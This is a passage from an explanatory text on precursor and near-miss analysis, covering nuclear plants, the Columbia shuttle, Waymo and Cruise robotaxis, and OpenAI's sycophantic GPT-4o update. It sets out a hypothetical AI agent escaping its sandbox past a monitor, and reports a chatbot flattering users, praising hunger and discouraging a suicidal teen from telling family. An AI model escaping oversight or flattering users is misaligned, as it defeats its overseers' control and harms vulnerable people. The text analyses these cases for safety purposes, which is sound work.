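A degraded condition is a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. An upset is a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million or the plant's probability of core damage after a lasting loss of feedwater and its main means of removing heat, whichever is higher. This rule excludes routine shutdowns. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls precursors "important" at 1 in 10,000 or more and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or more. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

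A relief valve at the South Texas Project shows how much the score can depend on other faults. In October 2024 the valve failed to open during a test because of a loose electrical connection, and it had probably been impossible to operate manually since November 2021. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, treated manual operation as failed for one year, the longest period the method counts. For 36 hours of that year a second relief valve was also out of service. The model calculated an added risk of 0.56 in a million, too low for a precursor. Fires inside the plant, which the model did not include, added about 0.49, and other faults that overlapped with the valve's failure added 1.4. The total of about 2.5 in a million made the event a precursor. Hunter corrected several parts of the plant model while scoring the event, so the event also changed the risk analysis.

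Analysts can miss overlapping faults because plants usually don't have to report the failure of one of several parallel pumps or generators, and because the analysts look back no more than a year. They send their analysis of each precursor to the plant for a 30-day review, and the plant can then use the finished version in its own safety work.

### Davis-Besse again, with numbers

In February 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid in leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through the carbon steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the steel was 165 mm thick, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the coolant. The plant's owner concluded that the crack responsible had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

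Two more faults came to light that year. If the lid had burst, emergency pumps would have drawn water first from a tank and then from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building, where leaked water collects. Loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump's screen. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) calculated the combined effect over one year. The largest contribution came from a large leak and can be calculated by hand. The chance of such a leak was 3 in a million per hour, or about 0.026 over 8,760 hours. Operators would fail to switch the pumps to the sump 1 time in 100. The sump would block 1 time in 5, and if it did, the pumps would be unable to handle the restricted flow 4 times in 5.

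| Path after a large leak | Calculation | Probability in the year | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators fail to switch to the sump | 0.026 × 0.01 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| They switch and the sump stays clear | 0.026 × 0.99 × 0.8 | 0.0208 | No |
| The sump blocks but the pumps cope | 0.026 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.0010 | No |
| The sump blocks and the pumps fail | 0.026 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0042 | Yes |

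The probabilities of the two damaging paths add up to about 0.0044. In the plant's normal condition, the same kind of accident had a probability of about 0.0000024. Including smaller leaks and other sequences, the NRC calculated an increase of 0.006, which made the event a significant precursor.

The leak rate came from expert judgement and simulations of how the cavity might have grown, so the result is uncertain. Across the assumptions the agency considered realistic, the result ranged from about 2 to 30 in 1,000, which is entirely above the threshold.

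The damaged lid alone scored about 0.6 in 1,000, a tenth of the full result, when the sump was given its traditional failure rate and the high-pressure pumps were assumed sound. The sump and pump faults each scored only a few in a million when the lid was assumed sound. A hazard log that rated the three faults separately would have badly understated the danger.

The traditional failure rate for the sump was doubtful. Risk models had used 1 in 20,000 for years, but newer research suggested that debris could block sumps far more often. The 1975 study had found that changing its own figure a hundredfold made no difference to the result. That held while large leaks seemed extremely unlikely, but once the lid was close to bursting, the sump failure rate became one of the most important numbers in the analysis.

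### What the annual results show

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and identified nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. The decade from 2015 to 2024 had 74 precursors, fewer than any previous ten-year period of the programme. The programme has recorded no significant precursor since Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC published *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

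Hunter interprets the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the plants and the agency are controlling risk well. The low count is encouraging, but the number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk, because two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of it. Emergency diesel generators are also a concern, as they were involved in 16 precursors over the latest three years, equalling the highest number for any three-year period. Inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes were common causes of the inspection findings that contributed heavily to risk.

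Adding up the scores gives a rough test of them, because the sum estimates how many core damage accidents should have happened. For the significant precursors that the NRC lists from 1973 until Three Mile Island, the sum is about 0.9, and one accident happened. For those from then until 2024, the sum is about 0.1, and none happened. The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, because the NRC calculated the early scores after Three Mile Island, and two events account for most of the first total. One of them, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, scored 0.4.

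The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 0.001, the lowest score on the list. An unrelated event at Three Mile Island's own reactor in April 1978 scored six times as high. A regulator working down the list by score would have reached the Davis-Besse valve late, although that event offered the most useful lesson, because the score estimates how close one plant came to core damage and not how many other crews would misread the same gauge.

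### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety programmes rest on a simpler idea than the NRC's, which is that reducing minor accidents will reduce deaths in proportion. Managers often drew this conclusion from ratios of minor to serious accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies and found that for every serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

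Besides the ratio, this conclusion requires that minor and major accidents share causes and that a company's mix of accidents stay the same. Paper cuts greatly outnumber deaths in an office, but preventing them won't prevent a fatal fire. Heinrich's original records are also unavailable, so nobody can check how he classified the cases.

In a 2004 study of British railway incidents, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf found that events of different severity had broadly similar causes. They considered this qualified support for the idea that minor and serious events share causes in that industry. Evidence from other industries is less favourable. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen reported in 1998 that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be lower when non-fatal accidents were higher. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, managers had taken a falling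 rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. An independent panel led by James Baker criticised this in 2007, because slips and falls are a poor guide to whether a tower is overfilling with fuel.

The evidence therefore supports learning from a minor event when it shares specific steps with a major accident, but not using the total number of minor events to measure catastrophic risk. A stuck relief valve is informative about a meltdown because an analyst can trace the remaining steps from one to the other.

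### When a near miss reassures people

Even a relevant near miss may teach people the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused trouble but the position of the sun happened to save the craft, and in the third the craft was lost. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, although the near miss had revealed the flaw.

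Dillon and Tinsley also asked people whether to drive a Mars rover when there was a 95% chance of severe weather, which would bring a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Of those told that the rover had already driven through bad weather unharmed, 75% chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information. Some difference is reasonable, since safe drives are evidence that the stated risk may be too high. But Dillon and Tinsley found that the same stated probability felt less dangerous to people who knew of the near misses, and they argue that this feeling led to the riskier choice.

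In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how nearly harm had occurred, for example a tree that had just missed a car. An incident report that reads "no harm, system recovered" may therefore make its readers less careful, while one that describes what would have happened a minute later may make them more careful.

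### Foam on the space shuttle

During the launch of NASA's space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to strike it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Engineers at first treated the strikes as serious anomalies. As shuttles kept returning with damage that ground crews could repair, managers began to classify foam as a maintenance matter and an accepted risk. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they did not give it the usual anomaly classification, and they let the deadline for explaining it slip until after Columbia's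 launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the earlier Challenger disaster. In triage terms, NASA moved foam strikes from "failed control" to "expected" without showing that they were harmless. NASA could not have shown this from the flight record, because by the rule used for the hospital's clean drafts, 112 earlier flights without a loss from foam were still compatible with a risk of almost 3% per flight.

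The *NASA Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) was a response to such failures. NASA's safety advisers had complained that the agency had no process for updating a hazard analysis when anomalies occurred. Under the new method, analysts group related anomalies, identify the physical mechanism behind them, and consider what it could do in worse conditions. For foam, they would have to consider a larger piece, a faster impact or a more fragile part of the wing. They then estimate how likely such a sequence is, allowing for existing safeguards and gaps in their understanding of the mechanism.

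Scoring events with an existing model can miss hazards that the model leaves out. If the model has no path from a foam strike to the loss of a wing, entering the strike as "true" changes nothing and the score is zero. Under NASA's method, analysts look for the missing path before they calculate. This method depends more on judgement than the NRC's does, so two teams may well rank the same anomaly differently.

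### What an AI version would need

Suppose an AI agent escapes from the isolated environment in which its developer is testing it. The developer knows that its monitor misses 1 escape in 20, and that its staff fail to stop a detected or undetected escape in time with the following probabilities: 1 in 100 after an alarm, and 1 in 2 without one. Entering the escape as having happened, the chance that the agent reaches an outside system is

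$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 0.035.$$

The escape would score 3.5%, even if staff stopped it and no harm resulted. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent and misses half of such escapes, the score rises to about 26%.

Developers mostly lack the information to score precursor events for their real systems. They need a model of the sequences that lead to harm, which for general-purpose systems depend on tools and users the developer may know little about. They also need failure rates for their safeguards that hold when an agent tries to get around them. Finally, they have to define the outcome they are scoring. Core damage is a physical state that engineers recognise at every reactor, while "loss of control" or "serious misuse" can mean many things. Narrower outcomes, such as unauthorised access to a customer's database or a stroke caused by a missed anticoagulant,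 are easier to score.

The law also requires that the NRC be sent the reports it scores, whereas proposals to make AI developers report near misses are still only a partial substitute for such a requirement. Even with plenty of reports, someone would need to score them and act on them, as OpenAI's unheeded warnings in 2026 suggest.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero and colleagues, borrows methods from nuclear power and other industries to trace paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society. It guides assessors in estimating the likelihood and severity of each. The framework assesses a system as a whole. No AI developer or regulator is known to run a programme that enters each reported event into such a model and publishes the resulting probability of a defined disaster.

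## Waymo, school buses and safety performance indicators

Self-driving taxis generate far more operating data than reactors do. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo also owns its whole fleet and can update the software in every car within two weeks. It is therefore unusually well placed to find out where its hazard analysis is wrong, if it measures the right things.

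### Metrics that can disprove a claim

Developers of automated vehicles often present their hazard analysis as part of a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for developers to keep testing those claims after release with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led its drafting, describes an SPI as a metric with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer must fix the vehicle or the argument even if nobody was hurt.

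An ordinary performance metric measures how well the system does overall, so it can look good even when an important claim is false. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human benchmarks (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). That is strong evidence about general safety, but a fleet with the same record could still drive past every stopped school bus, because such encounters make up little of its mileage and few would end in a collision.

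For years the best-known performance metric for self-driving cars was the disengagement rate, based on exits from autonomous mode like those in the California reports. For the 479 disengagements by four companies from 2017 to 2019, the model that Pan and colleagues used is

$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\left(x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}\right),$$

where $N_{mt}$ is the number of disengagements company $m$ had in month $t$ and $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles it drove that month, which serves as the exposure. The company's starting rate depends on $\alpha_m$, and $\beta_m$ is the monthly change in the logarithm of its rate. A negative $\beta_m$ means that the company is improving.

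In a Poisson model the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that, for example because a company changes its routes or has several bad weeks together. Pan and colleagues measured this overdispersion with

$$\phi = \frac{1}{\text{df}}\sum_t \frac{(N_{mt}-\hat\mu_{mt})^2}{\hat\mu_{mt}},$$

where $\hat\mu_{mt}$ is the count the fitted model predicts and df is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If the Poisson assumption holds, $\phi$ is close to 1. If not, the standard error of $\beta_m$ has to be multiplied by $\sqrt{\phi}$.

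| Company | Disengagements | $\beta$ | $\phi$ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The standard error of this trend was 0.011 before the correction, which made the improvement borderline significant. The corrected standard error is 0.016, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 30% rise over two years.

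A disengagement also usually depends on a human driver deciding to take over. If the car does something dangerous and the driver fails to react, the metric doesn't include it.

### Three indicators for one claim

Suppose a safety case contains the claim "the vehicle stops for school buses and stays stopped until their signals are off". The indicators below would test that claim. The thresholds are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

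| Indicator | Threshold | Event-free uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes a bus, or moves off, while the bus's stop arm is out | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters |
| The software recognises the bus's signals too late for a gentle stop | 1 in 200 encounters | 600 encounters |
| A remote assistant wrongly tells the car that the signals are off | 1 in 500 requests | 1,500 requests |

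The last column comes from the rule of three, which the hospital used for its clean drafts. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

With fewer clean encounters than this, zero failures would not be surprising even if the true rate were above the threshold.

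Suppose a car meets a school bus with its signals on once every 2,000 miles. The developer would then need 60 million miles without an illegal pass to support the threshold for illegal passes, which would take 30 weeks at Waymo's 2025 mileage. One illegal pass in that time would raise the requirement to about 95 million miles. The indicator for late recognition requires only 1.2 million miles, less than a week of driving, because its threshold allows a higher rate. The developer can therefore use it to detect a problem long before enough illegal passes have occurred to estimate their rate.

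Comparing death rates requires much more mileage. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

### Who noticed first

Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its cars broke this rule. The report dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring but recognised its significance only later.

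On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The descriptions differ enough that these may be separate events. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one incident on file, but inferred from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been others.

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had many more on video, because its buses carry cameras that record drivers who ignore the stop arm. In a letter of 20 November, it told Waymo it had counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the count starts with the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo's first known event.

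Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of the district's cases are therefore missing from Waymo's list. They may not have led to citations, or Waymo may have decided that they had another cause. A company that relies on citations will miss both kinds of case.

Waymo relied on more than citations. In October its engineers were already investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. That rate served as an SPI, whether or not Waymo called it one, and the engineers used it to find a cause within weeks.

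### A conflict between two rules

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

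Waymo could trace the behaviour to the new release because it knew which version each car was running, and only cars with that release showed the behaviour. The prediction method caused harm only in combination with the older rule about priority vehicles, so engineers who tested either one separately might have found nothing wrong.

In triage terms, this was a new cause of a known hazard, since any competent hazard log for a self-driving car would already include passing a stopped school bus. The new requirement was that staying still for a bus's signals must take precedence over moving out of the bus's way.

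On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and engineers installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had developed a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

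Waymo stressed that no collision had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This reduces the estimated risk, but the law requires drivers to wait partly because a child can step out from behind a bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them.

The comparison with human drivers is harder to assess. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August. Waymo's 19 passes are far fewer, but the comparison means little without knowing what share of the cars that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. A favourable result would support the claim that Waymo's cars pass school buses less often than people do, but the claim that they stop for school buses would still be false.

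### What happened after the repair

Five of Austin's 19 cases came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo did not have the updates installed in every car until 17 November, so those cases do not prove that the updates failed. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

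Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its recent fixes were sufficient. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement that they had "meaningfully improved" performance. Waymo has restricted its service over another hazard. NHTSA noted in the recall notice that Waymo limited freeway driving while it developed a remedy, after its cars were found to be able to enter closed freeway construction zones. Waymo may have treated the two hazards differently because it had no repair ready for the construction zones but believed it had already fixed the school bus fault. That belief needed testing, and pausing at school times would have protected children in the meantime.

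By mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24. About five weeks of school had passed since the letter of 20 November, and the old rate would have produced seven or eight cases in that time. Even with no change in the rate, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the count could not show whether the update had helped.

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed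 the bus.

The report contains no evidence that the rule about priority vehicles contributed, so the November repair would probably not have prevented this event. The remote assistant was a risk control for cases in which the software had low confidence, but here the assistant's wrong answer turned a correct stop into a violation. An indicator that tracked wrong answers from remote assistants would have counted this event under the right cause. A count of illegal passes would have combined it with those caused by the earlier fault and made the software repair look less effective than it was.

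Waymo also seems to have suspected that its cars had trouble recognising the signals. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to them. A district official told the newspaper that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Every car can repeat the same mistake until a repair works, although a working repair can correct thousands of cars at once.

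### The recall query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The hazard therefore persisted, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen, since the higher count after the repair could reflect a longer period, more cars on the road and more people watching for violations.

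The public cannot calculate the rate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the right measure of exposure. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found that the agency's filing marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If the citation record is complete, it is good evidence of improvement. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the original fault in about seven weeks of autumn 2025. There were roughly 20 weeks of school from the end of March to early November 2026, and by the rule of three, having no citations in that time implies a rate below 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. An improvement that began in March probably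 came from something Waymo changed after the recall repair. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a camera or police officer has to record the violation and someone has to issue the ticket.

The query and the NTSB's investigation were both still open in late November. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo had meanwhile issued two more recalls, days after the state barred it from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Stopping correctly and then moving off too soon resembles the school bus fault, which is a reason to look for a shared weakness. But a shared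 weakness can't be assumed, because the same behaviour had a different cause in the January case.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In a more serious case, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car moved when it should have stayed still. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and because the taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

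Pulling over was a risk control, meant to prevent a damaged car from blocking the road and causing another crash. The collision revealed a new hazard because the control could move the car while someone was trapped beneath it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after certain collisions. As with Waymo's rule about priority vehicles, a feature meant to keep the road clear had made the car move when it needed to stay still.

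Cruise's disengagement rate had fallen by about 7% a month in the California data, and the improvement remained after correcting for overdispersion. That trend could not have predicted this failure, because when a test driver takes over before a crash, nobody learns what the software would have done after the crash.

Regulators could not learn from the crash promptly because Cruise did not tell them clearly what had happened. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that employees had shown officials video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and that poor internet connections had interrupted some showings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Without that detail, the event looked like a crash that a human driver had caused and the taxi could hardly have avoided, so triage based on that account would have identified no new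 hazard or requirement.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Other Cruise cars had been driving with the same fault for the three weeks before that. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports, and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

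### Counting incidents from news reports

Outsiders who can't see a company's records often turn to public incident databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much such a database reveals. They compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, with the collision reports that companies testing in California must file. Borrowing from epidemiology, they then assigned each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

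The phases from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was low partly because the news-based series had no incidents in 54% of months, a phase that never occurred in the California series, so those months could not match. Among the remaining months, about a third agreed, compared with about a fifth expected by chance, so the database is still a poor guide to the rate of collisions.

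Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts could do better by combining the incident reports with knowledge of the industry. They read the reports themselves rather than convening a separate panel to test this, and judged Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023 to be turning points. Two of these roughly matched shifts in the California collision data. They had already analysed that data, so the match is weak evidence that a panel that hadn't seen it would succeed.

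Their reasoning also assumes that developers rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect miles driven. Waymo's August 2025 release is a counterexample. An expert who relied on this assumption could have dismissed the rise in school bus violations as a result of fleet growth, but Waymo's engineers were tracking the rate and found a fault.

### What companies must report

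The main US reporting duty for automated vehicles comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The June 2025 version requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They must report many lesser crashes monthly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

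The order covers crashes, so Waymo did not have to report driving past a school bus without hitting anyone. Manufacturers must separately notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. As in aviation, this deadline depends on the company's own finding. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, but its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December. California has begun to cover violations that cause no crash. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

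UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, defines reportable events more broadly. Its examples include potential safety-relevant gaps as well as collisions, so a fault could be reportable before it causes a crash. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, update vehicles when they find a problem, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. A wider UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for a vote in June 2026, adds a safety case and regular reports on performance in service. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan, can enforce such duties through vehicle approval. The United States does not use that system, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

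## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and hazards recognised after release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this did them no good. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Waymo's engineers could recognise an illegal pass because Texas law defines it, but OpenAI had no comparable standard for recognising sycophancy.

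Some results were merely silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the chatbot told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Other results were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

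### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once, and by Sunday staff had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

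Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI had rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made it too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

### What the training changed and the tests missed

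After a model's initial training on text, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, the total score is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k,$$

where each $r_i$ measures something such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and $w_i$ is its weight.

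The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Adding a signal can weaken the main one without altering it, because an answer that gains more from user ratings than it loses on other signals now gets a higher total score. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its post gives no results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

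Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group trying the new model with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the group preferred the new model's answers and was more likely to come back daily. However, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote in its post that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in this hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with three employees' account that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

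Sycophancy was a known hazard before the update. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it, and a competitor, Anthropic, had built a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI had no test of whether a new model followed the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company had not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the launch process.

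### Findings and new requirements

OpenAI's two posts promise a series of changes. The table pairs each with the finding that best explains it.

| Finding | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Good user metrics outweighed the testers' doubts | Let problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good |
| The testers had sensed a blind spot in the other measures | Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision |
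| No launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process |
| Automated tests were too narrow, and A/B tests lacked signals that would reveal sycophancy | Improve both |
| The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process did not check for it | Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Spec |
| The loudest complaints came after everyone had the update | Sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment before launch |
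| OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce it | Announce updates, including small ones, with their known limitations |
| Training relied too much on short-term feedback | Give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback |

The first change matters most because it would have reversed the April decision. Several of the others are too vague to verify. For example, a manager who overruled the testers again could claim to have given their views more weight than before. OpenAI also promised a sycophancy test but did not state what score would stop a launch.

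### From flattery to delusion and suicide

In March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

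Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His conversations about suicide began before the April update, so it can't be the whole explanation.

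Some employees had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using an OpenAI model, and many users were becoming attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, but these steps addressed only one customer and one kind of use.

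In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

Flattery can contribute to emotional reliance, delusion and suicide, but each of these harms needs its own entry in a hazard log. A less flattering tone may stop a chatbot from endorsing a delusion but do nothing to connect a suicidal user with someone who can help.

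### Estimating how often it happens

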